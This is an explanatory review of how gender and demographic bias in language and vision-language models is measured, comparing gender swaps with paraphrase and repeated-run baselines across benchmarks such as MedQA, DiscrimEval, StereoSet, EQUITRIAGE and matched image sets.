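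Bias can have a consistent direction even when the individual changes are no larger than noise. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu et al., 2026) asked models to score job applicants under six kinds of names, combining three racial groups with two genders. In four hiring tests, scores varied no more across names than they would across repeated calls with identical input. But the groups differed systematically, by 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale, with names typical of white men scoring lowest. In two other tests, scores varied more than noise would explain, but no group scored consistently higher. Inconsistency scores would miss small, steady effects like those in the four hiring tests, while an average over all applicants can detect them.

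The number of versions also affects the score. A researcher who counts a text as inconsistent if any of its versions gets a different answer will find more inconsistency with six versions than with two, even if the model's answers vary only by chance. Morla and colleagues show that when the groups don't matter and the noise follows a bell curve, the spread of scores across six groups is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two runs. In an early draft of their paper, they had mistaken a ratio of about 2.4 for substantial disparity. With three versions and yes-or-no answers, the "any change" rate is always 1.5 times the average rate for pairs. Chalehchaleh and colleagues also tested a neutral job title, and report that up to 35.1% of statements got inconsistent labels across the three versions. The rates for pairs with the same model were 23.1% to 23.6%, so the higher figure is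 the same instability counted differently.

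## Why a gender swap must be compared with a harmless edit

Language models sometimes change their answers after edits that should make no difference, so some of the answers that change after a gender swap would also have changed after a harmless rewording. In *Compared to What?*, Zihao Yang and colleagues swapped the gendered words in 919 medical exam questions from the MedQA collection, each about a patient whose gender has no bearing on the diagnosis. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. When the researchers instead reworded one sentence in each original question without changing the patient's gender, the model changed its answer on 14.1%.

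The difference is about seven questions, which could easily be chance. Anyone who saw only the first figure might conclude that a patient's gender affects one diagnosis in seven. The rewording is a baseline edit, a change that should not matter and so shows how much a model reacts to any edit. Counter-GAP uses another baseline edit, swapping names of the same gender.

### What else a gender swap changes

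Changing a patient's gender in a text requires changing the words that express it, such as "28F", "woman", pronouns or a first name. The replacement might be a rarer word, or one that the model has mostly seen in other contexts, and either difference could affect the answer. Epidemiologists call an intervention like this a compound treatment because it changes several things at once.

Yang and colleagues connect the problem to an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance, which means that every way of giving the same treatment has the same effect. If swimming helps the knees and running hurts them, exercise has no single effect on the knees. Similarly, if a model responds differently to "28F" and to a woman's name, the effect of gender depends on how the text expresses gender.

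Epidemiologists can define the treatment more narrowly, try several versions and check that the results agree, or look for conditions under which an average over the versions is still meaningful. Yang and colleagues take the averaging approach, measuring whether gender swaps change a model's output more, on average, than harmless edits of the same size.

Even if a swap changes more answers than a paraphrase does, the excess could come from an unusual word or name. The researchers acknowledge that they are measuring the average effect of particular wordings, which may differ from the effect of gender.

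### A paraphrase of the same size

For each text, the researchers calculate what share of its tokens (words or pieces of words) the gender swap changed. They then ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and changes the same share, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts all fail, they use the closest paraphrase that doesn't exceed the target. In one text, a 28-year-old woman writes that she gets a "somewhat intense" ache when she sneezes. The gender swap changes one of the 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changes one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

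The size of the harmless edit matters because models react more to larger edits. Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about whether a patient could manage at home when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens in the patient descriptions, and 14% when they altered 60%. Almost any gender swap would look harmless compared with a heavy paraphrase.

Counting changed answers misses smaller shifts. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer is still yes. The researchers therefore also compare the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer. Let P be these probabilities for the original text, Q the probabilities after an edit, and M the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

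JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

where the sums run over the possible answers. It is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap at all. For text i, the excess effect of the swap is

Dᵢ = JSD(original, swapped) − JSD(original, paraphrased)

and a standard paired test shows whether the average excess is above zero.

The JSD measures the size of a change but not its direction. If there is a reason to expect a particular direction, the researchers use a regression,

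Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the model's output on the swapped text minus its output on the baseline text, dᵢ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and εᵢ is whatever the swap doesn't explain. A negative β means that making the person a woman lowers the output.

To check the method, the researchers swapped the gender in 100 patient descriptions and asked Llama 3.1 8B, "Is this patient male?" The swap changed 87% of its answers, 84 percentage points more than a paraphrase did. Adding one year to the patient's age had almost no effect. In simulations with no real effect, the tests gave false positives about 4% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The method therefore detects very large effects and rarely reports an effect that doesn't exist, but these checks provide less evidence about its ability to detect small ones.

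### Which gender effects survived

On MedQA, the result depended on the model. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 derivative changed 7.4% of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase. Both figures are about half those of the small model, but the gap between them is larger (1.4 points instead of 0.8) and statistically significant (p = 0.038 for changed answers and 0.016 for the JSD). The evidence is modest, since only the JSD result would remain significant after correcting for testing two models. Still, ranking the models by raw changes would make the small one look more sensitive to gender, even though the evidence for a gender effect is stronger for the large one.

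The researchers next re-examined the MedPerturb dataset. MedPerturb had reported that gender and writing style influence models' medical advice. It has 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions about the care the patient needs. The team tested two Llama 3.1 models with four edits: swapping the gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language. They measured the change in five ways for each question, which made 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests, all with colourful language and the smaller model. None of the 60 gender tests was significant.

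A third dataset, a set of professional biographies called Bias-in-Bios, showed a clear gender effect. The researchers asked two Qwen3 models whether each person was a professor or a nurse. They measured the answer in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "professor" to the probability of "nurse". Changing the gender in a biography to female lowered the log-odds by about 0.5, which cuts the odds of "professor" by roughly two fifths.

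This effect hardly ever changed an answer. The models were so confident that the log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, so a shift of 0.5 changed the answer only in very close cases. For Qwen3-32B, the swap changed just 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did, or about 31 of 4,472. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, Qwen3-8B's excess in changed answers was no longer significant, but the effect was still easy to detect with the regression.

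The last case is DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios about high-stakes decisions, which also has some wording faults. The researchers compared a white 60-year-old man with 14 other profiles that differed in gender, race or age. On Llama 3.1 70B, changing the person to a woman raised the log-odds of a favourable "yes" by 0.33 on average, and changing the person's race to Black raised them by 1.00. None of the 14 differences was significant when compared with the effect of paraphrasing, on either the 70B or the 8B model.

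Hiring tests show the same problem. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on recruitment tasks and found that non-demographic edits to a CV sometimes affected the rankings as much as changing the candidate's gender or race.

### Where the comparison is too strict

A paraphrase can change the meaning. "Fairly intense" may suggest more pain than "somewhat intense", and a model that responds to the difference might be reading the text correctly. The baseline then includes real medical information as well as sensitivity to wording, so a gender effect has to be larger to exceed it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a null result means the swap is indistinguishable from the baseline, which is a weaker claim than that gender has no effect.

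A milder baseline for MedPerturb added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." The gender edits didn't have a larger effect than this addition either, so an overly strong paraphrase is probably not the only reason for the null result.

However, a sample of 100 patients may be too small. If a gender swap and a paraphrase each change about 5% of answers, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, and the excess would have to reach about 8 points to be significant after correction for multiple tests. The significant excess for the larger model on MedQA was 1.4 points. The JSD is more sensitive than a count of changed answers, but 100 patients are too few to rule out a gender effect of a few points.

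A more basic problem is that comparing only the sizes of changes ignores their direction. For example, a gender swap might raise the log-odds of "yes" by 0.5 in every scenario, while a paraphrase raises them by 0.5 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 0.5 in the other half. A test of size would find no difference, even though the swap helps one gender every time and the paraphrase has no net effect.

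Real swaps probably combine the two. Suppose a swap shifts the log-odds by a constant g, plus a random amount with standard deviation s that any edit would cause. The swap's average shift is g. The average squared shift is g² + s² for the swap and s² for the paraphrase, so the excess is only g². For small changes, the JSD is roughly proportional to the squared shift, so it has the same weakness as Counter-GAP's ΔI. If g is a fifth of s, the average shift is expected to reach significance with about 100 texts, while the excess squared shift needs about 10,000.

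The DiscrimEval result is seriously limited because the raw effects of 0.33 and 1.00 are average shifts with a direction, while all five measures the researchers tested ignore whether an edit made "yes" more or less likely. They argue that their regression doesn't apply as directly here because every profile is compared with the same reference. But they had the log-odds for the original, the changed profile and the paraphrase in each scenario, so they could have compared the average shifts. The apparent racial effect would be an artefact if the paraphrases also raised the log-odds by about 1 on average, but it might well be real if their average shift was close to zero. The published results don't settle which happened.

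The choice of score therefore affects how much a benchmark needs a baseline edit. An inconsistency rate counts every changed answer, so it is hard to interpret without a baseline. The accuracy difference needs one less, because random changes mostly cancel out. In Counter-GAP, any harm done by the editing also cancels out, because half the original texts are masculine and half are feminine. In DiscrimEval, however, every edit starts from the same white man, so a model that answers "yes" more often after any edit would seem to favour everyone else.

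### Repeating the same input

A simpler control is to leave the text alone and run the model again, which shows how much its answers vary by chance.

Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick (2024), in *FAIRPAIR*, built this variation into a bias score for generated text. They gave models openings such as "John is a man working as a doctor" and the same sentence about Jane, and sampled many continuations of each. They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite John's continuations to be about Jane, because the tool that scores the text might otherwise react to the gender. In their example of this problem, a toxicity detector rated the same sentence 14% more likely to be toxic when it was about a "black man" than when it was about a "white man".

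Let B be the average difference between a rewritten John text and a Jane text. Let V₁ be the average difference between two rewritten John texts, and V₂ the average difference between two Jane texts. The score is

F = B² / (V₁ × V₂)

A score of 1 means that the John and Jane texts differ no more than texts about the same person do. Across six models, from GPT-2 to InstructGPT, scores ranged from 1.00 to 1.04 for the words used and from 1.00 to 1.09 for sentiment.

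These scores look negligible, but F has the weakness described above because it compares sizes. If sentiment follows a bell curve, a score of 1.09 could come from an average shift of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers found statistically significant differences for every model except GPT-2. The two largest models used more words about professional skill, finance and technology for John, and more about family, hobbies and a caring personality for Jane.

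In AgentFairBench, Morla and colleagues gave job, loan and medical profiles names from six demographic groups. They submitted each input two or three times to measure the noise. Six scores tend to spread further apart than two by chance alone, so the noise estimate must also be based on six scores.

Their correction uses the repeated runs to estimate how far apart six scores would be by chance. The researchers scale this estimate separately for each profile, because a model's scores may vary more on some profiles than on others. Before the correction, the spread across groups was larger than the noise in 32 of the 40 combinations of model, task and prompt they looked at, and afterwards in only 10. They attribute those 10 to a model that repeats its answers almost exactly, so its measured noise is close to zero and even a trivial spread looks large in comparison.

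Morla and colleagues also test whether score differences consistently favor the same groups. They shuffle the group labels among the six versions of each profile 10,000 times and check how often the group averages are as far apart as the real ones. Shuffling can't change the gap between a profile's highest and lowest scores, so the test detects only differences that recur across profiles. They found the small but consistent effects in four hiring tests this way, where the variation between groups was only 0.16 to 0.31 times the run-to-run noise.

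Noise can also hide an effect. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had four models score 572 CVs and drew up a shortlist of five for each of 11 jobs. When they reran GPT-6 Luna on unchanged CVs, an average of 29.6% of the shortlist dropped out. Shortlisted CVs dropped out 37.0% of the time when the line "Gender: Female" was added, and equally often with "Gender: Male". Luna scored CVs with the female line 0.33 points out of 100 higher than those with the male line, but the difference was not significant. For JEV, a model that chooses among fixed options and gives nearly the same score every time, a difference of only 0.12 points was significant. Luna's estimated gender effect is larger, but its scores vary eight times as much between runs, so the study does not establish whether the effect is real.

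Repeating the same input doesn't measure sensitivity to wording, though. The fourth model, Laya, gave identical scores in all seven runs, so its measured noise was zero. Adding "Gender: Male" pushed 17.6% of shortlisted CVs off the list, and adding "Gender: Female" pushed off 15.7%. Most of this effect probably comes from the editing, because almost any added line, including a name or a region of origin, moved candidates down by about one or two places. Compared only with a noise level of zero, both results would look like strong gender effects.

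Yang and colleagues found the same gap between the two controls on MedPerturb. They sampled ten answers to every question and tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did, but only two of the 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gender swap exceeded the sampling baseline on two of the three questions, but did not exceed the paraphrase baseline on either of those two. The two tests use different statistics, so the stricter baseline may not explain the whole drop from 14 to two.

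### Changing the name and the gender separately

The medical swaps in *Compared to What?* changed gendered words, while many benchmarks also change the person's name. In EQUITRIAGE, their emergency triage test, Young and Matthews changed both in the main experiment and each one separately in two additional versions. In one, they changed the gender but kept the name, so "Keisha, 59-year-old female" became "Keisha, 59-year-old male". In the other, they kept the gender and replaced the name with one typical of the same gender and race, such as Aaliyah for Keisha.

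The table shows how often each edit changed the urgency rating across 9,346 patient descriptions. For edits that change gender, it also shows the ratio of cases where the woman got the less urgent rating to cases where the man did.

| Model | Edit | Ratings changed | Woman less urgent, per man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gender and name | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| | Gender only | 19.2% | 1.00 |
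| | Name only | 18.5% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gender and name | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| | Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| | Name only | 9.9% | – |

When Young and Matthews ran 500 unchanged descriptions through Gemini twice, only 0.4% of the ratings differed. Changing the gender altered 19.2% of ratings, far more than 0.4% but only slightly more than the 18.5% altered by a new name of the same gender.

Changing both gender and name affected fewer of Gemini's ratings than changing either one alone, which is odd. Young and Matthews suggest that ratings are more stable when the name matches the gender. But the name also matches the gender in the name-only version, and the ratings were no more stable there. A likelier explanation is that they ran the single changes through a different hosting service from the main experiment. They report only enough outputs to cover the edited descriptions, so they seem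 to have compared these with original ratings from the first service. Any difference between the services would then count as an effect of the edit. The 0.4% wouldn't reveal this, because both of the runs behind it used the second service. Extra random changes would also pull the ratio towards 1, so Gemini's 1.00 is somewhat weaker evidence that changing the gender words alone doesn't push ratings in a consistent direction.

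DeepSeek's results are easier to interpret because all of its runs used the same service. Changing the gender affected only 1.1 percentage points more ratings than changing the name, so counting changed ratings shows little difference between the two edits, but the direction of the changes is clear. Based on the published ratios, when only the gender changed, the woman was rated less urgent in about 6.7% of pairs and the man in 4.3%, a net effect of 2.4 points against women. When the name changed to match, the net effect against women was 4.4 points. Because the disadvantage nearly doubles when the name changes too, treatment variation irrelevance fails for this model. Anyone reporting a single gender effect for DeepSeek should therefore specify which words they changed.

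## Missing and imperfect pairs in stereotype, decision and image benchmarks

Benchmarks also test whether language models prefer stereotypes, make fair decisions about people, or judge men and women differently in photographs. Some of these benchmarks have no gender-swapped copies of their examples, and others have copies that differ in more than gender.

### A stereotype test without a swapped control

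StereoSet, a 2021 benchmark, includes a test in which a model reads a sentence such as "My mother came into the house" and rates how likely each of three sentences is to come next. One fits a stereotype ("She started cooking and cleaning"), one goes against it ("She started drinking beer and playing pool"), and one is unrelated. The bias score is the share of items on which the model rates the stereotypical sentence as more likely than the anti-stereotypical one. A score above one half counts as bias.

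BERT gave the cooking sentence a probability of 0.99998 and the beer sentence 0.99995, and this tiny difference counts as much as a large one. But Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024), in *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, consider the main flaw to be the lack of a gender-swapped control. A model might prefer a continuation because it is shorter, uses different vocabulary or describes a less unusual event. To rule this out, we would need the model's ratings of the same continuations for a father.

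Dawkins and colleagues therefore added a gender-swapped copy of each item. The swap reverses the labels, because a sentence that fits the stereotype of women usually goes against the stereotype of men. They define the strength of the bias on an item as

s = p(stereotype) − p(anti-stereotype) − p(anti-stereotype, swapped) + p(stereotype, swapped)

This is the sum of two gender effects, one for each continuation. Each effect is the continuation's probability with the gender that fits the stereotype minus its probability with the other gender. Anything that raises a continuation's probability equally for both genders cancels out.

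| Original opening | Continuation | Original gender | Swapped gender | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the population is male | They are considered aggressive | 0.9994 | 0.9997 | 0.006 |
| | They cry a lot | 0.9836 | 0.9894 | |
| My mother wore a polka dot dress | She likes to bake all day | 0.9986 | 0.9930 | 0.969 |
| | She wanted to earn another degree | 0.0253 | 0.9888 | |

StereoSet's original score counts the first item as biased because BERT gave "aggressive" a higher probability than "cry a lot" for men. But BERT also did so for women, by nearly the same margin. Although probabilities this close to 1 can hide large differences, the log-odds are also similar, favouring the aggressive sentence by about 3.3 for men and 3.6 for women.

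In the second item, the apparent bias remains. Almost all of it comes from the sentence about the degree, which BERT rated as very unlikely for the mother and very likely for the father. However, the swap also changed the dress to "polka dot pants", so the two texts aren't a minimally distant pair, and some of the 0.969 could come from the clothes. Testing a mother in polka dot pants would separate the effect of gender from the effect of the clothes.

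Dawkins and colleagues score a whole model by averaging s over the 10% of items with the highest values, which gives 0.31 for BERT. This average would be positive even if a model's values were scattered evenly around zero, so it can help compare models but can't show whether a particular model is biased.

The swapped copies also showed that BERT's ability to recognise an unrelated sentence depended on gender, which the original test couldn't detect. After a sentence about gentlemen gathering for a men's retreat, BERT correctly gave a low probability, 0.015, to an unrelated sentence about tomorrow's weather. When the first sentence was changed to ladies and a women's retreat, the probability rose to 0.9985.

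Dawkins and colleagues tested only BERT and modified versions of it. Across 76 versions, the strength score had almost no correlation (0.04) with fairness on a separate task about occupations. A better-controlled stereotype test therefore doesn't necessarily predict bias on other tasks.

### Why two stereotype benchmarks disagree

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) compared StereoSet with CrowS-Pairs, a similar benchmark from 2020, by using both to rank about 20 versions of four older models, including some modified to reduce bias. If the benchmarks measure the same thing, the rankings should be similar. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.325.

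Some items compare two adjectives instead of two genders. One describes a woman who talks about herself as if she were very "beautiful" or very "weak". A model may prefer "beautiful" simply because it is the more common word in that sentence. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar rewrote such items so that the same sentence describes a woman in one version and a man in the other. They also corrected or removed other faulty items, which left 410 of the original 462. The correlation rose to 0.447.

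They then sorted the items into four types of stereotype: personality traits, attitudes and beliefs, roles and behaviours, and physical characteristics. Roles and behaviours, such as whose duty it is to wash the dishes, account for 53.5% of CrowS-Pairs but only 22.0% of StereoSet. When the researchers weighted the items so each type counted equally, the correlation rose to 0.667. With a second way of scoring the sentences, the three correlations were 0.289, 0.346 and 0.571.

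These results are only weak evidence that the gender swaps made the benchmarks agree better. With about 20 models, a rise from 0.325 to 0.447 could easily be due to chance, and the editing also fixed other faults. The rise after balancing is larger, but some of the weights are extreme. Fewer than 5% of the CrowS-Pairs items concern physical characteristics, so about nine items determine a quarter of the weighted score.

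The mix of stereotypes doesn't explain all of the disagreement either. Within roles and behaviours, the correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.303, compared with 0.787 within personality traits. So two benchmarks made entirely of gender-swapped pairs can still rank models differently.

### Decision prompts that change more than gender

DiscrimEval, the decision benchmark that Yang and colleagues compared with paraphrases, does have a version of each scenario for every group. Its 70 scenarios ask for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether someone should get a scholarship or a kidney transplant. Three genders, five racial groups and nine ages make 135 versions of each scenario, or 9,450 prompts. The versions should differ only in those details, but a language model wrote them, and *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*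 (Christian and Mazor, 2026) found that much of the other wording varies too.

One scenario is about a person who wants to join the military. The 60-year-old white woman is "elderly", but the 60-year-old Hispanic woman is "young". Among the 30-year-olds, the Black, Asian and Hispanic men are "young", but the white and Native American men are "not young". If a model recommends the Hispanic woman more often than the white woman, it may be responding to the age words rather than to race.

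Christian and Mazor measured how common such differences are by removing the race words from groups of five prompts that should have differed only in race. In 91% of the groups, the remaining texts were not identical. They don't give the same figure for gender, but some faults clearly vary with it. The pronouns for the same person change partway through in 24.7% of the prompts about women, 22.3% of those about men and only 0.3% of those about non-binary people. An unfinished "a(n)" appears before the person's age in 33% of the prompts about women and 27% of those about men.

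A fault that is more common for one gender creates a content effect, which more scenarios written in the same way wouldn't remove.

A few scenarios have more basic problems. In two of them, "yes" is bad for the person, because the question is whether to block a caller or suspend an account. In another, the gender given is the therapist's, but the race is the patient's.

Christian and Mazor rebuilt the benchmark from templates. They wrote each scenario once, with gaps for race, gender, pronouns and matching verb forms, so nothing else can vary. They estimate that one researcher could check 70 templates in less than two hours, while checking 9,450 separate prompts would be impractical for most teams. They dropped five scenarios and stopped varying age, which had produced implausible cases such as a 20-year-old retired schoolteacher. The new set has 65 scenarios, two genders and four racial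 groups, which makes 520 prompts.

They tested Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 on these prompts and on a version of each scenario that didn't mention race or gender. They used a regression to test whether race and gender helped predict the log-odds of "yes" after controlling for the answer to the neutral version. Race and gender did help for both models (p < 0.001). Both models favoured Black people, and Qwen also favoured women. Stray words such as "elderly" can't explain these biases, because every version of a scenario now has otherwise the same wording.

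Models could favour different genders in the same scenario. In the scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 in log-odds, while Qwen favoured female applicants by 0.22.

Adding race and gender to the neutral prompts moved the log-odds up or down by an average of 1.34 for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. These figures are hard to interpret as bias because they don't show the direction of the change, and because the neutral prompts also differ in using "they" and different verb forms. The experiment also had no baseline edit for comparison.

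Christian and Mazor don't compare bias scores on the old and new prompts, so we can't tell how much the faults distorted the results. The overall direction of the bias may not have changed, since Yang and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 70B on the original prompts pointed the same way, though not significantly.

### Photographs in which the surroundings reveal gender

Hirota and colleagues tested whether the objects and backgrounds around people differ between photos of men and photos of women in four benchmarks. A classifier given only a list of the objects that software had detected in each photo guessed the person's gender correctly 70.6% of the time on FACET, 73.3% on MIAP, 76.3% on COCO-gender and 81.3% on PHASE. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, because there were equal numbers of men and women. Another classifier, which saw each photo with the person blacked out, was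 right 58% to 66% of the time.

Equal numbers therefore don't make the photos comparable, just as they didn't make the passages in GAP comparable. But it isn't always clear what counts as content. If the lists included ties or dresses, some of the accuracy came from what people were wearing rather than where they were.

Hirota and colleagues then masked some of the objects or blurred the background and measured the bias scores again. The score is the percentage of "yes" answers for men minus the percentage for women, on questions about personality, skills and jobs. The table shows some results for the mildest edits, which masked 10% of the objects or blurred the background lightly.

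| Model | Benchmark | Edit | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | COCO-gender | Blur | −1.13 | −3.01 | 166% |
| InternVL-2.5 | MIAP | Mask | +0.83 | +0.42 | 49% |
| Qwen2-VL | FACET | Mask | +0.65 | +0.92 | 41% |
| Qwen2-VL | PHASE | Blur | +3.82 | +4.92 | 29% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | COCO-gender | Mask | −3.69 | −3.22 | 13% |

The percentages look large mainly because the original scores are small. The 166% change is less than two percentage points. Qwen2-VL's 41% change on FACET is only 0.27 points, while its 29% change on PHASE is 1.10 points. Still, a shift of one or two points matters if the measured bias is no larger than that.

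The edits also changed which models looked least biased. Among five models, excluding a sixth whose score was almost exactly zero, Qwen2-VL had the lowest score on the original FACET photos but the second highest when 20% of the objects were masked. However, three of the five had similar scores on the original photos (0.65, 0.68 and 0.72 in absolute value), so the original ranking was weak evidence of which model was least biased.

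Masking objects and blurring backgrounds show that the surroundings affect the score, but they don't separate the effect of gender from the effect of content, because neither edit swaps the person's gender. The score could change even in a perfectly matched set of photos. For example, if a model judges men and women differently only when it can see a stethoscope, masking the stethoscope would reduce a real gender effect. Blurring the background may have revealed a bias in LLaVA-OneVision that the surroundings had hidden, or it may have created one by making the photos look unusual.

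Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing each bias score with its average relative change under such edits. They would consider a model with a score of 0.05 and an average change of 10% more reliably unbiased than one with a score of 0.03 and a change of 50%. But changes of that size would put the first model between 0.045 and 0.055 and the second between 0.015 and 0.045, so the second would look less biased throughout. Reporting the change in percentage points would avoid this problem.

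A search program that ignores gender provides clearer evidence that surroundings alone can produce a bias score. In *Balancing the Picture*, Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) used COCO, a large collection of captioned photos. They replaced words such as "man" and "woman" in the captions with neutral ones, then used a simple word-matching program to find captions similar to a given caption. The bias score compares the shares of men and women in the photos from the top 25 results with their shares in the whole collection, and is zero when there is no difference.

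The word-matching program scored 0.29, and CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, scored 0.28. When the researchers used equal numbers of men and women, the scores were 0.25 and 0.24. Choosing photos at random gave 0.14, because the score can't be negative and small samples rarely split evenly by gender. The word-matching program scored higher than random choice because men are over-represented in COCO's sports scenes and women in its kitchens, so captions about similar scenes often belong to photos of people of the same gender. A researcher who saw only CLIP's score might blame CLIP for a pattern in the photos.

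### Matched images and how natural they are

Hirota and colleagues avoided AI image editing because image generators reproduce stereotypes themselves and may change several features at once. Smith and colleagues used AI editing to build matched pairs from COCO photos with one person in them. They had an image-editing model redraw the person as a man and as a woman, then put each version back into the original background. Both images in each pair are edited, so the comparison isn't between a real photo and an altered one. Some edits were poor, and the researchers kept only those that sufficiently resembled real photos.

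A later dataset, from *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), changes less of the person. The researchers started with 48 photos of people in six occupations and used a Google image model to make ten versions of each photo, one for every combination of five racial groups and two genders. The edits changed the face and, where necessary, the hair or accessories, but were meant to leave the clothes, pose and background alone. The researchers' checks found the intended race and gender in 97.9% of the 480 images.

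Gender gaps remained in this matched set, but their direction depended on the question. When models had to choose between two people, they tended to pick the man as the higher earner and the woman as the one they would feel more comfortable approaching. When they saw one person at a time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus and Llama 3.2 90B all put men in higher salary brackets. GPT-5 and Llama gave women higher education levels, while Qwen gave men higher ones. A fifth model, DeepSeek-VL2, repeated the same answers too often for its average gaps to be informative.

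Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's answers on their images with its answers on VisBias, a set of unmatched real photos. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence, in the study's units, between the answers for each gender and the overall distribution of answers.

| Question | Gender | Unmatched photos | Matched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | Women | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| | Men | 11.7 | 4.7 |
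| Education | Women | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| | Men | 7.0 | 0.8 |

The researchers take the larger gaps on VisBias as a sign that the surroundings distort the result. This is plausible, but the two sets contain different photos, so the comparison has the same weakness as comparing GAP with Counter-GAP. Matching also didn't reduce every gap. On education, the divergence for Black people was 2.5 on VisBias but 4.9 on the matched images. A cleaner test would compare the 48 original photos with their own edited versions.

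Face-only edits can look unnatural. They may put a man's face on a body that looks like a woman's, make someone seem older, or change their expression. Chen and colleagues report that their main findings held up when they checked for several of these problems, but they describe the results as disparities under one particular editing method, not as the pure effect of gender or race. Changing the clothes as well could make the person look more natural, but the pair would then differ in more than the face, much like the StereoSet item that replaced the dress with pants.

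Other matched sets consist of computer-generated images. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used three of these sets to test reward models, which score images and help train image generators. They note that the matched images are not strict counterfactuals, because earrings, facial hair or small parts of the background sometimes change along with race or gender.

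The reward models tended to give higher scores to people whose gender matched the majority in an occupation. This effect was strongest in a set that shows mainly faces and weaker in one that shows people at work. Abdel Magid and colleagues suggest that uniforms and workplaces make the models rely less on gender. Plain portraits are easier to match, but if this explanation is right, they may exaggerate how much gender affects the scores of ordinary photos.

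Generated images may also affect the measured bias because they are not real photos. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) gave models several photos with captions as examples before asking them to caption a new image. When the researchers replaced the example photos with images generated from the same captions, the models showed less gender bias. Most models also mentioned gender less often, but the bias was lower even among captions that did mention it. This is only indirect evidence about matched benchmarks, because the generated images were examples and not the images under test. Researchers could check for this effect by testing the same model on real photos, generated copies that keep the person's gender, and gender-swapped copies.

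## Where gender swaps fail and where content differences matter

Some texts have no valid gender-swapped copy. Young and Matthews could not swap the gender in 22 of the 9,368 patient records in EQUITRIAGE, their emergency triage test, because the complaints involved pregnancy, the ovaries, the cervix, the testicles or the prostate. They used these records to measure accuracy but left them out of the paired comparisons.

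The number is low partly because they had already dropped 4,577 obstetric visits, roughly 2% of all visits by women, before drawing the sample. If a model misjudged the urgency of pregnancy complications, nearly all the harm would fall on women, and no gender-swapped pair could show it. A benchmark could cover such cases by comparing the model's ratings with nurses' ratings and checking whether the model makes more mistakes on pregnant patients than on equally ill patients who aren't pregnant. This would reveal worse care for pregnant patients, though it wouldn't measure a gender effect.

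Leaving a text unpaired is usually better than including a false swap. A model may change its answer because a man with ovarian pain is implausible, and the benchmark would count that change as bias. Counter-GAP's annotators filtered out swaps that contradicted common sense, but this only catches obvious problems.

Other swaps seem sensible but may change the right answer. In EQUITRIAGE, the two models that tended to rate women as less urgent did so most strongly for chest pain. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent rating in 91 pairs and the man in 10. But a patient's sex is relevant to heart disease. Young and Matthews cite a study in which women under 50 hospitalized with a heart attack died there at more than twice the rate of men the same age. On that evidence, a younger woman might deserve a more urgent rating than a man her age. Heart attacks are more common in men, however,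 at least before old age, which matters when the cause of the pain is still unknown.

We can't tell from the ratio of 91 to 10 whether the model is biased, because a model that made a small, medically justified allowance for sex would also change its ratings mostly in one direction. Young and Matthews caution that they measure disagreement between ratings, not harm, since nobody has established the right rating for the swapped patient. The best remedy is probably to have doctors rate both versions, much as Winogender's annotators judged every sentence with every pronoun.

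### When the answer should depend on gender

After "The woman is nice, isn't", the next word should be "she". After "The nurse is nice, isn't", a model that predicts "she" is relying on a stereotype. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) calls the first case factual gender and the second stereotypical gender. Its benchmark has 91,490 prompts covering both, and the experiments used 6,992 of them.

They used it to test a bias-reduction method that finds the neurons contributing most to stereotyped answers and sets their output to zero. The table shows the average probability that Llama 3.1 8B gave to each kind of answer before and after they switched off 50 neurons.

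| Prompts | Neurons off | Expected gender | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 0 | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| | 50 | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
| Factual | 0 | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| | 50 | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The method made the model give less probability to the stereotyped answer on stereotypical prompts and much more to neutral words such as "they". It also made the model worse at factual gender, which a benchmark with only stereotypical prompts would not have shown. The model's preferred answer was right on every factual prompt before the change, but wrong on about a tenth of them afterwards.

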